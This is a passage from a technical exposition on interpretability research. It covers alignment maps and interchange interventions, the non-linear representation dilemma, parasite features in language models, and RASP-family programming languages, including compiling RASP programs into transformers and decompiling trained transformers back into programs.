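Chalmers objected that the mapping must support counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The labels A and B fit the four seconds the rock went through, but they don't cover what it would have done if someone had heated it after the first second. A machine that really alternates would go from A to B whenever it was in A, even in circumstances that never arise. He also requires that the system divide into matching parts.

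Causal abstraction seems to meet both requirements. Interchange interventions test what a network would have done with different internal values, and the alignment map divides the network into parts. But researchers still have to decide which mappings to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that looser rules may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

### Any network, any algorithm

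Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible function can serve as the alignment map, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers interchange interventions and rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
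2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations from which the network gives that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
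5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely satisfies the second, provided its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but earlier work suggests this is rare.

The construction is easiest to see on hierarchical equality, with an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is left equality. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for left equality and one left over. The alignment map can send the activations for input number n to the pair (n, n), so input 17 goes to (17, 17). Each half of the pair then identifies the whole input, so the first half alone determines left equality.

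Let the base, (A,A,B,C), be input 1 and the source, (D,D,F,F), be input 2. Copying the first half of the pair from source to base gives (2, 1), which no ordinary run produces. The algorithm still answers "false" for this pair, because the left objects are equal in input 2 and the right objects are unequal in input 1. The alignment map has to convert (2, 1) back into activations, and nothing yet determines which ones, so it can use any activations from which the network answers "false". By the third assumption, there are enough of these to give every swapped pair its own, so the map stays invertible.

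The same swap can be made to support a different algorithm. If the variable is the identity of the first object, copying it turns (A,A,B,C) into (D,A,B,C). Both pairs are now unequal, so the answer should be "true". The alignment map can convert (2, 1) into activations from which the network answers "true", so although the map is formally a change of coordinates, it is in effect a table of the algorithm's answers.

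This construction uses the same trick as Putnam's, except that the network has to be in a different state for each input, where the rock had to be in a different state at each moment. Chalmers's requirements don't exclude it, because the re-expressed network has separate parts that respond correctly to every permitted intervention. The problem is that we can choose the parts after seeing the answers.

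### Maps that a computer can learn

Nobody could write down the map in the proof for a real network, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested maps that a computer can learn. The simplest was the identity map, which uses whole neurons and picks them one at a time. Next were orthogonal maps, as in DAS. The most flexible were reversible residual networks, or RevNets. Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ and computes

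$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. However complicated these are, one can undo the layer by computing $x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1)$ and then $x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2)$.

They first repeated the DAS experiment on hierarchical equality. Orthogonal maps again gave much lower IIA for the two equalities at the third layer than at the first, but with a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The RevNet results therefore provide no evidence that the network combines the equalities as it goes deeper.

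RevNets also removed a difference in IIA between two algorithms for the same task. The task was to compute "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)", where $a$, $b$ and $c$ each say whether two objects are equal. A network could compute the two "ands" separately, or it could compute "$a$ or $c$" and combine the result with $b$. With orthogonal maps, IIA at later layers was higher for the second method and fell towards 0.5 for the first. With RevNets, it was almost perfect for both.

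The results for untrained networks are more worrying. On hierarchical equality, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA on a perceptron with random weights, where chance is about 50%. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used indirect object identification (IOI) as a language task, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" has the order ABBA, so the answer is Juana. Only the two larger models ever learned the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

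The theorem doesn't cover these untrained networks, since they break its fifth assumption. They also can't satisfy the full definition of abstraction, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing and the network still gives its original wrong answer. They can reach perfect IIA only because the test uses only swaps between different inputs. Researchers should therefore always report a network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA.

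Sutter, Minder and colleagues tracked IIA through the training of the model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect from the start, while with one or two layers it reached that level only later in training. With orthogonal maps, IIA roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition that the model stores the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify it formally, and they note that orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

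The non-linear representation dilemma is about which maps to allow between a network's internal states and an explanation's variables. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, a high score is very weak evidence for the explanation.

Flexible maps don't always succeed, and a low score may mean only that the search failed. The ten-layer RevNet scored only about 50% for the identity of the first object, although the activations seemed to contain that information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the RevNet's limited capacity. Failure can also depend on how long the map trains. For the untrained Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. In another test, on five versions of the largest model with different random seeds,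 the search found no good alignment for one version that had learned the task.

### New names

The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. The maps they learned did work on sentences outside the training set, but those sentences contained the same names as the training sentences. The team therefore repeated the IOI experiment on the largest model with different names in the test set.

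| Model and alignment map | Same names in training and test | New names in test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, RevNet | perfect | no alignment |
| Trained, RevNet | perfect | perfect |
| Trained, orthogonal | nearly perfect | reasonably high |

Testing on new names distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one, which IIA on familiar names failed to do. This is probably because the map for the untrained model had learned facts about particular names. The trained model processes new and familiar names similarly, so a map that isolates the order of the names can work for both.

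Geiger, Harding and Icard argue more generally that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This is a good reply to Putnam, whose labels for the rock's first four states can't be used to predict what happens in the fifth second. To label the next state, someone must first work out what the machine would do and then choose the label to fit. Christopher Potts, who helped to develop DAS, addressed sceptics of interpretability in a 2025 blog post, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Later work on alignment maps cites the post among works that call for careful interpretation, with attention to robustness and generalisation.

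Testing on new inputs can rule out a map that has memorised its answers. It is less useful against a map that exploits real but unrelated parts of the network, which even a linear map can do.

### Interpretability illusions

An earlier dispute about linear maps began with *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), in which Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion". In this illusion, patching along a direction changes the output even though the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Parasite Features*, the patched direction combines two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, so the activations don't vary along it from input to input, but moving them along it would change the output.

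Suppose a layer has two neurons and the output is the value of the second. The network stores a bit $e$ in the first neuron and always leaves the second at 0, so the state is $(e, 0)$ and the output is always 0. Patching along the diagonal between the two neurons, with $e=1$ as the source and $e=0$ as the base, moves the state from $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and raises the output to one half. The patch makes it look as if the bit influences the output, which it never does in an ordinary run.

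Makelov and colleagues considered such patches unfaithful because they use the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation can also have a component in the null space. If the network stored the bit in both neurons, so that the state was $(e,e)$, and later layers still ignored the first neuron, the same patch would move $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and correctly change the output from 0 to 1.

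Wu and colleagues are right that a component in the null space doesn't show that a patch is misleading. The important difference in this example is whether the second neuron follows the bit on ordinary inputs, which is easy to check. The check is harder when both directions are active during the network's normal operation.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues study this harder case. They call a direction discriminative if it separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't, and steering if moving along it changes the output predictably. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction, making the network appear to use the property to produce the output although the two directions are causally unrelated in the network.

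Their main example comes from English grammar. A competent language model chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. The subject's gender should make no difference, so "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" both take "is". Suppose someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before on every input. An alignment map can still join the new neuron to the direction that controls the verb, making gender appear to decide between "is" and "are".

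Let $g$ be the value of the gender neuron, negative for masculine and positive for feminine. Let $n$ be the position along the number direction. The verb is singular if $n$ is negative and plural if $n$ is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, with $n=-1$. The table shows what happens when a map copies one coordinate from "the woman" into "the man".

| Alignment map | "The man" $(g,n)$ | "The woman" $(g,n)$ | After the swap | Verb |
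|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| Rotation by 45 degrees, stronger gender neuron | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) | plural |
| Linear map with coordinates $g$ and $n-g$ | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | plural |

The linear map copies $g$ and holds $n-g$ fixed, so raising $g$ by 2 also raises $n$ by 2. The choice of coordinates creates a link between gender and number that the network doesn't have.

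The general formula shows why a linear map can do this more easily than a rotation. If an invertible matrix $\Phi$ re-expresses the activations and the swap copies the first coordinate from source to base, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, w,$$

where $r$ is the first row of $\Phi$, $w$ is the first column of $\Phi^{-1}$, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The swap measures the difference between the two states along $r$ and adds that amount of $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction. In other linear maps they can differ, provided that $\langle r,w\rangle=1$, so the swap can measure one property and change another.

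### When a parasite exists

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists under fairly general conditions. Write $\psi_D$ for the discriminative direction and $\psi_S$ for the steering direction, and suppose for simplicity that they are perpendicular. The proof uses $r=\psi_D$ and $w=\psi_D+\lambda\psi_S$, where the number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the swap steers. Five quantities matter:

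- $a$: inputs with the property lie above $a$ along $\psi_D$, and those without it lie below $-a$.
- $b$: the output changes to one kind above $b$ along $\psi_S$, and to the other kind below $-b$.
- $m$: the furthest that any ordinary state lies from zero along $\psi_S$.
- $p$: the largest distance along $\psi_D$ between two inputs of the same group.
- $q$: the smallest distance from any ordinary state to a steering threshold.

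A swap between the two groups moves the state by more than $2a\lambda$ along the steering direction. To be sure of reaching the right side, this has to be at least $m+b$. A swap within a group moves the state by at most $p\lambda$, which has to stay below $q$ so that the output doesn't change. There is a value of $\lambda$ that meets both requirements if

$$\frac{m+b}{2a} < \frac{q}{p}.$$

A parasite is therefore possible when the network places the two groups far apart and the members of each group close together. Networks often do this for properties of their input, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues expect the condition to hold in many cases.

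The theorem needs an assumption that Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't list, which is that the network already agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs. The proof shows only that swaps within a group leave the network's output unchanged, and without this assumption that output need not match the algorithm's. A network that adds correctly meets the assumption for an algorithm that also adds correctly. The gender example doesn't meet it, because copying from one feminine subject into another leaves the verb singular, but the algorithm requires a plural. In their experiment on gender, they avoided this problem by training the map to leave the verb unchanged when both subjects had the same gender.

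The corresponding theorem for rotations has stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify the difference between the groups. It requires $a > m+b$, and the spread of each group along both directions must be small compared with $q$. In the gender example, the rotation therefore works only with the stronger neuron. (The printed proof subtracts $\psi_S$ from $\psi_D$, which moves the output the wrong way. Adding them fixes the proof.)

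### Parasites in language models

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then stretches the first two coordinates, which adds at most three parameters. Sutter, Yao and colleagues first trained it to make gender control the verb in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. It succeeded at many layers, and more consistently than a rotation alone. They then tried other models and tasks. Odds in the table are the factor by which a swap shifted the model towards the intended word, at the best layer for verbs and at layer 22 for sentiment.

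| Property copied from the source | Output that changes | Model | Result on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of the subject | singular or plural verb | Qwen2 1.5B | odds shift by a factor of 17 |
| Gender of the subject | singular or plural verb | GPT-2 Medium | odds shift by a factor of 12 |
| Whether a review is about entertainment or food | positive or negative verdict | Llama 3.1 8B | odds shift by a factor of 37 |
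| Whether the last digits of two numbers add up to 10 or more | sum changes by $n$, for any $n$ from 1 to 9 | Llama 3.1 8B | correct in at least 96.6% of cases |

Nobody would propose these as explanations, so they do little harm by themselves. The last row matters because it is a variation on an explanation that researchers did propose. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. One hypothesis in a benchmark for interpretability methods was that Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for whether there is a carry. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the interchange test, most clearly at layer 20.

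Three pieces of evidence suggest that it is a parasite. The first comes from moving many prompts to different points in the map's two-dimensional plane and recording how the output changed. Prompts with a carry were separated from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the same plot for a real feature, the grammatical number of the subject. There, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

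They then removed the plane from the activations, and Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the plane held the model's only record of the carry, Llama should have got roughly half of the sums wrong. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13, so the drop is slightly larger than for a random plane, and the plane may have some minor role. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues note, other components may also have compensated, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the plane.

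The variation in the table is the most persuasive evidence. The same kind of map, at the same layer, could make a carry change the sum by 7 instead of 10, even though Llama doesn't add 7 when it carries. A kind of map that fits every number from 1 to 9 would probably have fitted 10 whether or not the model had a carry variable at that layer, so its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model has one.

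### Possible remedies

Restricting alignment maps to rotations rules out the table of answers in the theorem, because a rotation can't give every swapped state its own destination. This is a strong reason to begin with rotations, but the restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence against that hypothesis, including recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. Rotations may also find parasites. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone made gender shift the odds of a plural verb by a factor of about 13, slightly more than the map with stretching did.

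A penalty for complicated maps would allow non-linear representations but make them harder to claim. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, the small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property itself, even if the network doesn't use it. Some researchers also trained the probe on arbitrary labels to measure how easily it memorised them. Others reported accuracy alongside complexity, or measured the combined description length of the probe and its errors. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, researchers never agreed on a solution. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one is still useful, since the Pythia results show that training reduces the complexity a map needs. But the comparison doesn't establish how complex a map can be before the alignment should be rejected. A penalty would also hardly affect a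 parasite that needs only three extra parameters.

Testing on new kinds of input is a better defence against memorised answers, as the experiment with new names showed, but it doesn't reliably catch parasites. In the experiment on reviews, the test sentences used nouns and adjectives that never appeared in training, and the parasite still shifted the odds by a factor of 37. It generalised because the model does distinguish entertainment from food and does have a direction that controls the verdict, even though the explanation is wrong about the connection between them.

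Finding a parasite therefore requires evidence about that connection. Sutter, Yao and colleagues recommend inspecting the geometry but admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network operate independently. Perpendicularity suggests independence but doesn't prove it, because a linear map can change the angle between two directions. A more informative check is whether ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces the output the explanation assigns to them, since a change of coordinates doesn't affect the answer. Removing the supposed variable gives separate evidence, as does training the same kind of map to produce an effect nobody believes in.

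Llama may still have a carry variable. It gets the sums right, so it must account for the carry somehow, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest that it may store the carry non-linearly. Finding such a variable would require a more flexible map, and any success with that map would need even more careful checking.

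## Programming languages for transformers

Nobody can look up whether Llama uses a carry variable when it adds, because gradient descent set its weights without producing a description of the method. A researcher who builds a transformer from a known program has such a description from the start, but needs a language that people can read and transformers can run. Programs in that language must work on inputs of different lengths, because a transformer applies the same weights to short and long inputs. The logical formulas for XOR don't meet this requirement, since each takes a fixed number of bits.

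### RASP

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced a programming language for transformers, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its variables, called sequence operations or s-ops, are sequences with one value per position. Two s-ops, `tokens` and `indices`, come with the input. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

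An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, so `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. It can't move information between positions. In a transformer, the MLP performs elementwise operations.

Moving information takes two operations, which together correspond to an attention head. The first, `select`, compares the values at every pair of positions and returns a grid of 0s and 1s called a selector. Row $i$ marks the positions that position $i$ reads from. A selector is an attention pattern in which each position is either read or ignored. The second operation, `aggregate`, averages the values at the marked positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, and the third row marks the first two positions, the result at the third position is 15.

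RASP also has `selector_width`, which counts the marks in each row. With it, a program that counts how often each token occurs needs only two lines:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same_token)
```

On "a b a", the selector is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its rows contain 2, 1 and 2 marks, which are the counts.

A transformer can't count selected tokens directly, because attention weights always sum to one, however many tokens are selected. The usual solution is to put a start marker before every input and let every position attend to it along with its selected tokens. The attention head gives the marker the value 1 and every other token the value 0. A position that selects $w$ tokens then gets the average $x = 1/(w+1)$, and the MLP recovers $w$ by computing $1/x-1$.

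| Step | Part of the transformer | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the token | embedding | a | b | a |
| Select equal tokens | queries and keys | marker, 1st, 3rd | marker, 2nd | marker, 1st, 3rd |
| Average the values | attention output | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Convert to a count | MLP | 2 | 1 | 2 |

One attention head and one MLP are therefore enough. Real attention weights are never exactly zero, so the scores for equal tokens have to be high enough that the other tokens receive almost no weight.

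This program lets each token read the tokens after it. In most language models, a token can read only itself and earlier tokens. With that restriction, the same program would give 1, 1, 2. RASP-L, a variant that Zhou and colleagues used in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), makes this restriction the default.

### Transformers with a known answer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It works in six steps:

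1. Draw the program as a graph with a node for each operation.
2. List the values that each variable might take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. Translate each node separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that everything a part needs comes before it.
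5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of all other variables.
6. Merge the parts that share a layer and write out the weight matrices.

One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled transformer has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the computed fraction.

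Researchers can use compiled transformers to test interpretability methods. The compiler assigns every variable a place in the network, so they can check whether a method finds the right variables in the right layers. The original program isn't the only acceptable explanation, though. Many explanations of the XOR networks passed the same tests, and a method might return an equally correct rewording of the program.

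Writing enough programs was a practical obstacle. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 programs with their compiled weights in *TracrBench*, the largest with 2.7 million parameters. They hoped that language models would write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo, the best at the time, got only 57 out of 101 right, and people wrote the rest. GPT-4-turbo got 96% right when it wrote Python for the same tasks.

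Compiled weights are also, according to Thurnherr and Scheurer, sparser and simpler than any that gradient descent is likely to produce. They conclude that compiled transformers are suitable for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because a method that works on compiled weights may fail on trained ones. They expect methods that work on trained weights to work on compiled ones too. That is reasonable for a general method, though a tool designed for dense, overlapping representations might fail on compiled weights simply because they lack such representations. Lindner and colleagues similarly call evaluation on compiled models "a minimum bar".

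Even a little training can change how a compiled transformer works. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream by learning one matrix that every layer uses to read from and write to it. All other weights stayed fixed, and the training penalised any change in what each layer computed. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. They also compressed a program that sorts numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one to find its place in the sorted list. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled transformer had a separate direction for each possible place, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. The sorting algorithm may have survived this change, but the compiler's record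 of where each variable is stored was no longer correct.

*InterpBench* (2024) narrowed the gap by training networks towards a known program. Whereas DAS learns an alignment for a fixed network, interchange intervention training fixes the alignment and adjusts the weights until interchange interventions have the effects that the program predicts. *InterpBench* used a stricter version, which also trains components outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. This version produced networks that correctly implemented circuits from Tracr, while the ordinary version failed. The benchmark has 86 small transformers.

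*InterpBench* used the benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, was substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. *InterpBench* treats failure on these networks as a sign that a method won't be faithful on large language models. Success is weaker evidence that a method will be faithful on those models because, unlike ordinary training, the training here gave each network a single circuit and forced each variable into a chosen place.

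### What transformers can compute

RASP is convenient for writing programs, but its all-or-nothing selectors don't exactly match what attention can do. C-RASP, or counting RASP, is a variant without selectors that matches attention more closely. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, do simple arithmetic on the counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". The program accepts an input if its last rule is true at the last position.

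Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, illustrate C-RASP with a program for balanced parentheses. Write $\#$ for "the number of positions so far where". The program has four rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
O &:= \#\,\text{"("} & C &:= \#\,\text{")"}\\
V &:= O < C & D &:= (\#V = 0)\ \text{and}\ (O = C)
\end{aligned}$$

$V$ is true wherever the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones. $D$ requires that this has never happened and that the totals are equal. The string "())(" has equal totals, but the program rejects it:

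| Input | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $V$ | false | false | true | false |
| $\#V$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $D$ | false | true | false | false |

A program's depth is how deeply its counts are nested. $O$ and $C$ count symbols, so they have depth 1. $\#V$ counts the positions where a comparison of counts holds, so it and the whole program have depth 2.

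Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) that a C-RASP program of depth $k$ can recognise a set of strings if and only if a fixed-precision transformer with $k$ layers can. (Fixed precision means that the number of bits per activation doesn't grow with the input.) They also proved that for every $k$, there is a problem that these transformers can solve with $k$ layers but not with $k-1$. In their experiments, this hierarchy closely predicted how many layers transformers needed for problems with particular sequential dependencies.

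By the theorem, a program for a task shows that suitable weights exist, and a proof that no program exists rules out every transformer of the kind the theorem covers. For example, C-RASP can't express parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is even. But the theorem doesn't predict what training will find. Two layers can recognise balanced parentheses, but a trained two-layer transformer may not do so with these four rules. Redwood Research's explanation of its parenthesis classifier used the same two checks, but causal scrubbing confirmed it only partly.

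Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, take a first step from what transformers can compute to what they can learn. They study a learner that guesses all the weights at random until the transformer gets every training example right. Suppose a small transformer carries out a C-RASP program, and a larger one contains it if $M$ of the larger one's weights have suitable values. If each weight has $Q$ possible values, a random guess succeeds with probability at least $Q^{-M}$. The learner then has an error rate below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples is at least

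$$N = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(M\log Q + 3\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

For a fixed program, $M$ grows in proportion to the number of layers times the width, whereas a simpler argument that counts every weight would have the width squared. The bound covers only the number of examples, not the number of guesses. If a guess succeeds with probability about $Q^{-M}$, the learner needs about $Q^M$ guesses, which is far too many for any realistic transformer. Nobody trains transformers this way, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues haven't tested the result experimentally.

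*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* makes a more direct proposal about training, called the RASP length generalisation conjecture. It holds that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. Later researchers made the conjecture precise using C-RASP. Transformers may generalise this way because training finds the short program, and checking this requires extracting a program from a trained network.

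### From trained weights back to a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer exactly as a program and then remove as much of the program as they can. Their dialect of RASP, D-RASP, has the graded attention weights of a real transformer, and its matrices can contain any numbers.

The rewriting relies on a simple expansion. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$. Here $t_i$ and $p_i$ are lists of 0s with a single 1 that identifies the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the learned embedding matrices. An attention head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ gives the pair of positions $i$ and $j$ the score

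$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_j + P p_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One is $t_i^\top(E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j$, and the matrix in parentheses has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A person can read from it how strongly "a" attends to "b" without interpreting the hidden dimensions. The other three terms do the same for token-position, position-token, and position-position pairs. Each term becomes a `select` line in the program.

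The same expansion works for later layers if the transformer's normalisation steps are linear. Normally these steps divide by a quantity that depends on the activations, so Huang and colleagues replace that quantity with a learned constant. If the replacement changes nothing, the program computes exactly the same function as the transformer, but in practice they accept an approximation.

Exact programs become far too long to read as transformers grow. A transformer with one layer and one head needs only 13 lines, but one with four layers and four heads per layer needs 16,201,616 when each MLP is split into separate functions of its inputs. In the larger transformer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a line for every pair of variables.

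Huang and colleagues shorten the program by replacing parts of it with constants, using trainable gates that remove as much as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. They begin with large groups of lines, so they never have to write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "key equals query". They count the result as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

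They trained small transformers, with up to four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they chose the settings that generalised best to longer inputs.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules) | 17 | 14 | 9 |

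Every task they decompiled was one that generalised. The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols.

Many of the extracted programs are easy to understand. The one for finding the most frequent letter has three lines, even when it comes from the transformer with 16 million lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits)
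```

The empty selector gives every position equal weight, so the first line computes how often each token occurs. If we ignore markers, the frequencies in "a b a" are 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b". The second line uses these frequencies as scores for the possible answers, and "a" has the highest score.

| Task | What the extracted program does |
|---|---|
| Copy a string without repeats | records which token precedes each position, finds the position that the current token precedes, and outputs the token there |
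| Sort a list of numbers | attends most to the smallest number above the current one, and outputs it |
| Count up from one number to another | uses a table that maps each number to the next, with attention to start and stop at the right numbers |
| Balanced parentheses, nested at most four deep | compares the frequencies of "(", ")" and the start marker |

The copying program is an induction head, which researchers had already found in language models. The parentheses program uses the same method as the counting program for "a b a". Attention gives it frequencies instead of counts, but there is exactly one start marker, so the marker's frequency is the amount that each single token adds. The network allows another "(" only while the frequency of "(" minus that of ")" is less than four times the marker's.

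### How strong the evidence is

Decompilation tests a program by its outputs, which earlier sections showed to be a weak test on its own. The test is stronger here because the candidate programs come from the weights. Every line begins as part of an exact description of the network, so the method can't produce an arbitrary algorithm that happens to give the right answers. But pruning finds a sufficient part of the program and may discard a second copy of a mechanism, as with the two neurons that stored the same bit. A program can also meet the 90% threshold and still be wrong on some kinds of input.

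Decompilability is less closely linked to length generalisation than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues also trained ten copies of one transformer for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. For copying strings in which no two neighbouring tokens form a repeated pair, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. For a task that interleaves three majority votes, two could be decompiled although none generalised. The programs were fairly stable across seeds. All ten transformers trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different computation graphs. Some differences between circuits disappear in the program because it doesn't specify which head or layer performs each operation.

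For five formal languages, the networks generalised but the method could not decompile them, because making the normalisation linear changed their behaviour too much. These networks may still have used simple algorithms, since one of the five languages was balanced parentheses nested at most three deep, and the method succeeded for maximum depths of two, four and twelve.

Another of the five is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. It consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. Jiang and colleagues list languages of this form among those that C-RASP can't express, but the trained transformer scored 100% on inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the training length. It might fail on longer inputs, or on harder strings than those in the test. Still, success at three times the training length evidently doesn't guarantee that a task has a C-RASP program.

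Huang and colleagues don't claim that the method works on every network, and they haven't applied it to language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. A language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but nobody has extracted one with this method.

### Programs that a computer can check

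An extracted program may be hard for a person to follow, but a computer may still be able to analyse it. Jiang and colleagues propose C-RASP programs as surrogates for transformers, or simpler models studied in their place. They translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, because tools already exist for proving properties of Lustre programs. The translation turns each count $\#V$ into a running total that increases by 1 wherever $V$ is true.

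A model checker called Kind2 then tries to prove a property for inputs of every length, such as that two programs accept the same strings, or that one accepts only strings that the other accepts. If the property is false, Kind2 can return an input that violates it. No algorithm can answer every such question, because it is undecidable even whether a C-RASP program accepts a trivial language. Kind2 may therefore never reach an answer.

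Jiang and colleagues also search for programs automatically. Their method, simulated annealing, makes small random changes to a program and scores each new version, penalising wrong answers heavily and length lightly. It keeps every change that doesn't worsen the score, and sometimes accepts one that does, to avoid getting stuck. For each of 18 languages, they used 800 labelled strings for the search and 200 for testing. They combined the search with the checker in two ways.

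| Goal | What counts as success | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from examples | no errors on training or test strings | 13 of 18 |
| Find a smaller program equivalent to a given one | proof that both accept the same strings | 15 of 18 |
| Learn from examples within a given rule | no errors, and proof that the program never breaks the rule | 11 of 18 |

For balanced parentheses, the search used examples alone to find a program that was right on 99.5% of the test strings. When the search was instead given a correct program to match, Kind2 returned a counterexample after each wrong attempt, and the search used these to find a program that Kind2 proved equivalent. This took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds. On languages that C-RASP can't express, including parity, the search never reached 80% accuracy on its training strings.

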